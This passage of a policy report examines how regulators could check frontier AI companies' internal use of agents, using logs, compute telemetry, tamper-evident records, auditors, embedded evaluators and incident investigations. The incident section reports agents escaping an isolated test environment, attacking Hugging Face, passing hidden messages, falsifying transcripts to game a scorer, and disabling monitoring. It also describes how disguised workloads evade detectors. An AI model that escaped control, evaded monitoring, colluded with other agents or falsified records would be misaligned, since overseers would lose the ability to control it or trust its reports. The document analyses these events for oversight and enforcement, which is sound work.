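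| New York's frontier AI office, from January 2027 | Required filings; subpoenas untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes, for required filings |
| New York attorney general | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, under oath | Untested | No power in the RAISE Act | No, some basis is needed |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Yes, under oath | Untested | No general power | Yes, for general studies under section 6(b) |

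## Logs and computing records as evidence

A company's systems produce records during ordinary work, and these can reveal an agent that is missing from the company's inventory. Some records form an audit trail, a chronological record of who or what used a system, when, and with what permissions. Others are compute telemetry, which measures how much computing hardware is running, when, and under what kind of load.

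### Records that developers already keep

Large developers probably hold most of the records an investigator would want, because they need them to run their businesses. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect the leading companies to track their computing use closely, since they have to control costs and reserve hardware months before a large training run. Any company that uses agents for research has also had to decide what those agents may do.

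| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, which assigns work to chips | Which account started a training run, when and on how many chips | Whether a person or an agent was using the account, and why | Developer |
| Model access logs | Which accounts used which model, and how often | What they used it for | Developer |
| Permission records | What an agent could do, and from what date | What it did | Developer |
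| Code history | Who or what wrote and approved each change | How carefully anyone read it | Developer, or an outside code host |
| Agent transcripts | An agent's instructions and the steps it took | Whether any steps are missing | Developer |
| Bills and counts of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) | How much text a model processed | What the text was for | Developer, or a cloud provider |
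| Chip counters and power meters | How hard the hardware worked | Which model ran, for whom and why | Developer, data centre owner or electricity supplier |

A record is more useful to an official if someone other than the developer also holds a copy. When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has usage and billing records that the developer can't edit. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that commercial services already count the tokens in every request, and that Amazon's Bedrock platform also keeps its own billing records. It predicts that developers could soon comply with a rule requiring such counts. Developers don't bill customers for internal use, so the rule would have to explicitly cover employees' requests.

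### Four questions about one agent

Suppose California's attorney general has learned the name of the coding agent that a research group allowed to start training runs. He needs to know whether the agent had this permission before its review, what it could do, how many people and other agents used it, and what they used it for.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If the permission record begins on 4 August and the review file contains nothing dated before 20 August, the company needs to explain why it has no record of a review before the permission began. The job scheduler's records can confirm that the agent used the permission, for instance by listing a training run it started on 6 August. The official should also check that the review covered the same agent. Kwon and Casper point out that internal users can sometimes rewrite a model's standing instructions. Two log entries with the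 same model name may therefore describe quite different systems.

Counting users is harder because an access log records accounts, not people. Fifty engineers may share one account, while a single engineer may run 200 copies of an agent from another account. Whether the company used the model "extensively" could depend on the total, so the official has to ask how the company counted.

Permission records describe the formal rules. Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ, because a company may grant exceptions easily or approve an agent's requests as a formality. Scheduler logs and the code history are better evidence of what the agent did.

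Purpose is the hardest thing to establish from these records. A training job may carry a label like "experiment 212", which doesn't show whether the group was testing a spam filter or building the company's next model. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to label the jobs on a cluster and the logs of internal agents and chats. But companies would need shared categories, or the same work could count as "research" at one and "product" at another. Code history can partly help by showing which project a change belonged to. Public tests of a model can't replace internal records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

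Before asking for any of these records, the official should state exactly which claim he wants to test. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "We review our agents" is too vague to check. But an official could use the scheduler's log and the safety team's register of reviews to check a claim that every agent that started a training run between 1 July and 30 September had first passed the review in version 3 of the framework.

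Disproving such a claim takes much less evidence than confirming it. The claim is false if a complete register of reviews has no entry for even one training run by an agent. To confirm it, the official also needs evidence that the log includes every training run. Zhao allows for a further verdict, "undecidable", when a necessary record no longer exists. If the company lost part of the register when it moved its files, a missing entry doesn't prove that the review never happened. In court, that uncertainty would usually help the company, because the attorney general has to prove the breach.

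### What computing totals can reveal

Compute telemetry is much better at showing how much hardware ran than what it was used for. Two rough calculations illustrate the difference, using assumed inputs rather than measurements of any company.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Assume that a developer trains one on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

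10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Now assume that the developer runs 30,000 agents internally, each processing 100 tokens a second. Their model uses 10^11 parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, so a token takes 2 × 10^11 operations:

30,000 × 100 × 2 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^17 operations a second.

If each chip runs at the same speed, the agents need 1,500 chips. Chips often run less efficiently when they generate text, and at an eighth of that speed the agents need 12,000.

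In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assume for their simulations that one accelerator board (an AI chip with its supporting parts) draws a constant 250 watts, plus up to 850 watts for its work.

| | Training run | 30,000 agents, full speed | 30,000 agents, one-eighth speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Share of a 100,000-chip cluster | 100% | 1.5% | 12% |
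| Maximum power | 110 megawatts | 1.7 megawatts | 13 megawatts |
| Time to reach 10^26 operations | 29 days | 5.3 years | 5.3 years |

An electricity supplier could hardly miss the training run, but the agents are much harder to notice. If the same cluster also serves customers, the ordinary difference between day and night could easily exceed 1.5 per cent of its load. Even at 12 per cent, the agents' power use could look like a busy week of customer demand, because they generate text in much the same way as the company's public chatbot. A rule based on total operations would also miss them, because they would take more than five years to perform the number of operations that defines a frontier model.

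An official looking for one missing agent has even less chance, because on these assumptions a single copy uses between a twentieth and two-fifths of a chip. The official would have to look for it in the access logs and the scheduler instead.

Totals are more useful for detecting a large falsehood. Suppose a developer reports running 1,000 agents, which would need at most 400 chips on these assumptions, but its scheduler has set aside 12,000 chips for internal use. The developer would have to explain what it uses the rest for.

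### What researchers have tested

Most research on checking computing work comes from proposals to limit the training of very large models. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Meanwhile, researchers were working out how a government could check such reports without relying on the developers' word.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "compute accounting", in which an inspector estimates the total computation a cluster performed, then verifies what the operator says it was used for. If the verified uses account for nearly all of the total, the cluster cannot also have run a large undeclared project. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that would issue a receipt for each job, so that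 an operator could prove what it had run without revealing the details. This scheme exists only as a design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that hardware could recognise training from repeated changes to a model's weights in memory, and estimates that this might take up to three years to develop.

Experiments in 2026 tested the simpler task of telling training apart from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine built-in measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their software identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy on machines with up to eight chips, but did less well against some deliberately disguised training. Software under the operator's control normally reads these measurements,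 so the method also needs chips that protect the readings from tampering.

An inspector could avoid that problem by using a separate sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of current, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Accuracy again fell when the work was disguised in certain ways.

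Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the current supplied to one chip to check whether it was running only the work its operator had declared. The method records the current during declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current departs from that pattern. Over a day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It works only if the original recording is complete and honest.

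The evidence for whole data centres is weaker. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and communicating with each other, which gives the building's power use a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from this rhythm, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases, but all their data were simulated. Other work with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

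These methods could help enforce a limit on training, but they would help much less with internal-use rules, because none of the experiments tried to distinguish an employee's use of a model from a customer's. Rahman and Tajdari describe another system, WAVE, that can tell some families of models apart as they run, with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. But its measurements add at least 1,200 per cent to the running time, which makes it too slow for continuous monitoring. Even a perfect detector of training would not show whether an agent or a person had started the run, or whether anyone had reviewed the agent first.

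### Making records hard to alter

The company's own logs are therefore the main evidence for most internal-use breaches, and an official needs to know that nobody has changed them after they were written. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text is altered. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, describes a system that controls what agents may do and keeps a log in which every row contains a sequence number, the previous row's fingerprint and its own.

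In a toy version, a log records each day how many agents are allowed to start training runs. Each day's fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the number of agents and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts at 20. Later, someone changes the entry for 2 July from 15 agents to 14.

| Day | Agents | Calculation | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
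|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 14 | 7 × 20 + 14 = 154 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 July | 15 | 7 × 54 + 15 = 393 | 93 | 92 |
| 3 July | 14 | 7 × 93 + 14 = 665 | 65 | 58 |

The change on 2 July also changes the fingerprint for 3 July from 65 to 58. If the company sent 65 to an outsider on 3 July, anyone can see that the log has changed. If it sent nothing, it can recalculate the whole chain and present 58 as the original result. Two-digit fingerprints would often match by chance, but a real hash function such as SHA-256 has so many possible results that nobody knows a practical way to produce a different log with the same fingerprint.

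The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents and notes that a related method already protects the public logs of website security certificates.

The important choice is who keeps the fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the whole log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. The operator could instead deposit fingerprints with a time-stamping service or in a public log. A cloud provider could also hold a fingerprint or a full copy in storage that the developer cannot overwrite. California could ask developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a fingerprint of their logs with each internal-use summary, which would cost very little and reveal almost nothing about the logs' contents. If the attorney general later obtained the logs by subpoena, he could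 check that they matched the fingerprint.

None of this proves that the company logged everything. If the company had never logged the fifteenth agent on 2 July, the chain would have ended in 58 from the start and every check would have succeeded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

This matters for agents because the software that runs an agent usually also writes its record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited 16 agent frameworks and found that only this software wrote the record in all of them. When they altered records and asked AI models and people to examine them, the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. Zhao cites another result from that research, in which a hash chain over the agent software's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while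 a log kept outside the software caught them all.

For the coding agent, the job scheduler could provide this second record. The agent can't start a training run on the cluster without the scheduler, so an official could check that both logs record the same runs. A mismatch could expose a faulty agent or a careless team. But the same company runs both systems, so the comparison protects less well against dishonest managers. To protect against them, an outsider such as the cloud provider would have to hold one of the records.

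### What developers have to keep

SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only the unredacted versions of published documents. The text in AGORA sets no retention period for access logs, permission records, job histories or agent transcripts. A developer that routinely deletes its access logs after 90 days may therefore not be breaking any retention rule in the Act, although a court could order it to preserve them once a dispute has begun.

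Article 12 of the EU AI Act comes closer, since it requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao, it will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. An internal coding agent will rarely count as high-risk. Zhao also objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

A law could require developers to keep full transcripts, but these would be enormous. If the 30,000 agents in the example wrote all their tokens as text, they would produce about 260 billion tokens a day, or roughly a terabyte. A large developer could afford to store that, but reading one day's output at 250 words a minute would take about 1.6 million people a full working day. Transcripts may also contain employees' private messages and company secrets.

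A better rule would start with the shorter records: changes to agents' permissions, review files, the scheduler's list of training runs, and a daily count of the accounts using each model. Keeping them for five years would be reasonable, since New York already requires banks and insurers to keep the records behind their cybersecurity certificates for that long. Transcripts could be kept for less time. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase the contents of old entries while leaving their fingerprints, so a company could delete sensitive text without breaking the chain.

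Keeping records for longer would not make them easier to use. The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

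## Outside auditors and evaluators inside the company

Good records are useless unless someone competent reads them, and state offices have few people who can. Outside experts could do much of the reading, but their findings depend on what they are asked.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its framework. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators with employee-like access to the company's systems, staff and documents test whether its safeguards work. In a government inspection, officials can check either of these things, and the company has no right to refuse.

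In the case of the coding agent that started training runs without its promised review, an auditor would look for the review file and report that it was missing. An evaluator might never open that file, but would test whether the agent could do things nobody had approved and whether the company's monitoring would detect them. A company that held every review on time but did them badly could pass the audit and fail the evaluator's assessment. An inspector could look for the same file as the auditor, but would work for the state, and her findings could go directly to the attorney general.

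### What the law requires

Illinois is the first state to make frontier developers hire independent auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The yearly audits start in 2028, and a company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer gets 90 days before they apply to it, under the Act's text (Illinois General Assembly). The auditor checks frameworks, internal-use summaries and whether the company made false statements, but does not have to check whether it reported every critical safety incident, because the reporting duty is in a different section of the Act.

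The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. It may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which will be difficult, because no standard yet defines a rigorous audit of an AI developer, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

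The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, which must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

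The state therefore receives the same version as the public. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act still lets the company keep its redactions. Another clause exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to have one sometimes. The Act does not explain how they would get it.

The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The Act defines deployment as making a model available to outsiders, so it is unclear how long a company must keep a report about a model it only used internally.

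A missing audit is easy to detect because the company must publish a summary on its website every year, but an auditor may miss a skipped review. If the company gave 200 agents permission to start training runs in a year, one of them without a review, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have a 10 per cent chance of picking that one.

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Mondaq describes two laws the state passed in 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering the audits the law covers. From 2029, registered auditors must meet standards of independence and transparency and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules for "independent verification organizations", which will evaluate AI systems and models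 against laws and standards. These laws could supply competent auditors if the legislature adopts Governor Newsom's proposal to require independent verification.

Charnock and colleagues note that in Europe, the Code of Practice commits signatories to having qualified outside evaluators test their models. Testing a model does not establish whether the company followed its own procedures.

The White House accord is even looser. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep its pledge by commissioning a narrow test of one model.

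### The first two embedded assessments

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues, who studied this assessment for the research organisation GovAI, report that the tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR considered one of them very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with only remote access to the model would probably have missed it, which is good evidence for having evaluators work inside the company. But METR's account does not mention testing how staff respond when the monitoring raises an alarm.

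In the second assessment, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. They had planned a two-day visit, but the investigation took six days. They studied the agents' behavior using about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. The AI tools that helped them read this material cost roughly $400,000 to run. When the first set of transcripts proved too limited, they asked for a fuller one. They could question staff about how the company had compiled the data, but they could not question the model involved.

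METR's employee at Anthropic was testing a safeguard, and the team at OpenAI was explaining an incident that had already happened, so neither visit was a compliance audit. The work most relevant to the coding agent would be a review of what internal agents are allowed to do and how staff request and approve new permissions. Charnock and colleagues recommend such a review, but when they wrote in September, they knew of no one who had tried it.

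### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to since

In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would host evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI. The negotiations that followed were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing their trade secrets.

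Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

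METR is the only evaluator with these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will have less access than METR.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible.

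Both arrangements are small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is right if the aim is to certify that the company complies with all its rules, because a few evaluators cannot prove that every safeguard works. But a small team can be enough to find faults, as the single evaluator at Anthropic showed in March.

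Employee-like access also has a drawback. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, which found that models adapt their answers to who the user appears to be. They tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who uses an employee's account may see the model behave better than it does with other users.

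### Which terms would help a regulator?

Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. The last column of the table gives the answer to each question that would help an official enforce an internal-use rule, which sometimes differs from the one Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Question | Options | Most useful for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents; agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as intended | Permissions, since these records can show a skipped review |
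| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, because staff can explain what a record leaves out |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after an event, unannounced | Unannounced |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Access that the company cannot withdraw halfway |
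| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report, with the full text for the regulator |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, a government body | A government body |

A company that knows when evaluators will visit can prepare for them. It might hold the missing review the week before, or suspend the agent until they have left. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, partly because a company's systems change so quickly that findings soon go out of date. A company can't prepare for the arrival of evaluators who are already there, but it can still prepare for their questions, so they need the right to ask for any agent's file without saying beforehand which one they want.

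The value of a favourable report depends on who controls publication. Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. If ten developers hosted evaluators on those terms and only seven reports came out, a regulator would want to read the other three, since they may be unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator keeping editorial control.

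Redactions are harder to settle, because companies do have some legitimate secrets. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, tells Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A regulator could make the dispute much less heated by receiving the full report in confidence. A company has good reason to keep a passage from the public if a competitor could exploit it, but much less reason to keep it from an official who is legally bound to protect it.

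If a METR employee found that an agent had received its permission before its review, she could report it to Anthropic, and METR could publish the finding, subject to redactions. But SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her, or other outside testers, if she went to the attorney general. A law could require evaluators to report suspected breaches to the state, overriding any promise of confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators go first to the company's board, and later to government with serious concerns that other mechanisms have failed to resolve.

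Companies have a reason to go slowly in admitting outside evaluators, because the findings can become evidence against them. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, only the companies that host them take on this risk, so stricter terms could leave evaluators with nobody to evaluate. This is a strong argument against imposing strict terms on volunteers, but it also supports making assessments compulsory, since a company would then gain nothing by refusing.

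### When the company chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois forbids a developer from paying an auditor for a particular result, but an auditor may still be lenient because it wants the contract again next year. The Act does not require a company to change auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Evaluators who work alongside staff face more personal pressure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors who join the Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

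The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and an experiment showed how badly this kind of arrangement can fail. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the state's pollution regulator and covered 473 factories over two years. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their emissions, while independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

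For about half the factories, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then visited some factories unannounced to repeat the auditors' measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. In response, the factories cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely emissions varied between factories), and the worst polluters cut the most. The factories' owners and limits had not changed, so the old audits had evidently been protecting them.

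The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. It also concerned something that a second person can measure again. An official can likewise recheck whether and when a safety review took place, but nobody can remeasure whether it was thoughtful. The lesson therefore carries over fairly well to compliance audits and less well to embedded assessments.

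Illinois could copy most of the arrangement. Its emergency management agency is already due to charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could let it collect the auditors' fees the same way. Random assignment would be harder. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified for such work, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, choosing at random from even three or four auditors would prevent a company from picking the most lenient one.

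Back-checks would be the cheapest part to introduce. Suppose an auditor examines the files of 20 agents and passes them all, although four had no review. If an official then re-examines five of the 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four is about 72 per cent. An auditor who expects such a check has good reason to open the files. However, the official would need access to the files, and in Illinois the state currently receives only a redacted report.

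### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators keep permanent inspectors. Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because the main concern there is physical safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, normally at least two per site. Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent the section of its rules that requires operators to give inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

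The operators pay for most of this through fees, but the money goes to the commission, which hires the inspectors and decides where they work. The commission has also long limited how many years an inspector may stay at one plant, to keep inspectors from growing too close to the staff. METR's team has similar access to Anthropic's buildings and systems, but Anthropic invited it and can presumably end the arrangement.

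Even inspectors with these advantages can miss a serious fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage developed over several years while the commission had inspectors at the plant. The inspectors could go almost anywhere, but people rarely examined that part of the lid closely, and the operator had not cleaned or inspected it properly.

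An AI inspectorate would be easier to staff in one respect, because it could be small. Two inspectors at each of six companies would make 12 people, a third the size of the European Commission's evaluation unit. They could not test every safeguard, but they could check permission records against review files every week. Their main difficulty would be that they would be comparing each company's conduct with a framework that the company wrote and can rewrite. A nuclear plant, by contrast, operates under a licence with detailed technical limits, and its regulator can order it to shut down.

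### Proposals to make it compulsory

Hungary's proposal for the European Union goes furthest. In October 2026 its government circulated an informal paper calling for mandatory independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary wants the evaluators vetted and security-cleared in advance. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) explains that a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts could join a project while the company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work.

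The Commission can already give outside experts the same access to a developer's systems as its employees have, but only for a particular evaluation and on the grounds in Article 92. Hungary's team would be in place before anything had gone wrong. It would also examine models during development, where the AI Act's exclusions for research are strongest, so the EU would almost certainly have to amend the Act. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, accepts that access is necessary but points out that developers still partly define what counts as safe and as an adequate test, a problem that officials inside the company would face every day.

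The most detailed recent proposal in the United States comes from Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Amodei separately proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and risk assessments that would cover internal use, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). States could still set stricter rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that, under the proposal, the government could also block models it considered unsafe.

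Congress may instead weaken the one audit requirement that a state has enacted. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules in place of its own only if those rules also require independent audits of comparable strength. But Congress is not bound by that condition, and the draft House package that would replace the state laws could cancel the Illinois requirement before the first audit is due.

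## Investigations and lawsuits after an incident

Without regular audits or inspections, officials mostly investigate after something has gone wrong. By then they have a reason to demand records and often know which model to ask about. The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only internally, so it shows what the law can do when such a model harms someone outside the company.

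### How the break-in came to light

During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended, and an internal team notices at about the same time |
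| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity during a hacking test; on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
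| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to their own agents; they inform Hugging Face and start shutting down the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role to the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. Its on-call staff discovered on 27 June that agents were using a server to leave one another messages, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about this in early July.

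One of the two models involved was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the one OpenAI sells. The other, which carried out most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a small number of its staff used. Judged by the number of employees, that is hardly the "extensive" internal use for which SB 53 calls for a review. But the tests that led to the break-in launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, so an official who counted agents instead of employees could easily conclude that OpenAI's use was extensive.

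### What the two reports could establish

The outside investigators reconstructed the agents' behaviour well. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated scorer would mark their tests, rather than to steal the answers. Some joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

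OpenAI set the limits of this investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the warnings in May, OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

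OpenAI's report covers more of what happened, but the company is describing its own conduct. Its account of 27 June, for instance, does not explain why staff thought the test could continue. Neither team set out to answer the main questions for an official enforcing an internal-use rule: whether OpenAI had followed its frontier AI framework, and whether anyone had reviewed the research model's risks before staff began using it.

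### Was it a critical safety incident?

The break-in clearly falls outside the three parts of SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" that require harm. It fits the description "loss of control" of a model well, but no published account suggests that anyone was hurt or that the damage came close to the Act's threshold for catastrophe. A fall in Hugging Face's market value would not count toward that threshold, because the Act excludes lost equity value.

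That leaves the branch for models that deceive their developer. It has several parts, and the evidence on each is mixed.

| Requirement | Evidence that the break-in met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | "Scale" may not refer to training operations, which the Act counts |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated | The falsification was small in scale and aimed at an automated scorer |
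| An attempt to subvert controls or monitoring | Staff rely on transcripts to see what agents did | A program that marks a test may not count as "monitoring" |
| Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking, and nobody designed it to make agents deceive OpenAI | OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see what the models could do |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered | The deception itself may have to show the increased risk |

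There is a respectable argument that OpenAI had to report the break-in, but the company could reasonably dispute almost every part of it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considered whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois would require a report and found the answer "far from clear".

California's Office of Emergency Services was more definite. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings on the falsified transcripts. The office could reconsider given that evidence, but it is not publicly known to have done so.

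The public also doesn't know whether OpenAI sent the office a report anyway, because the Act keeps incident reports out of public records. If the deception branch did apply, and OpenAI discovered the deception when it linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, the 15 days would have ended on 4 August. The deadline would have been later if OpenAI learned of the falsified transcripts only after 20 July.

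A less dramatic disclosure may fit the definition better because it involved real monitoring rather than a test score. OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of the lawsuit California later filed. The state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

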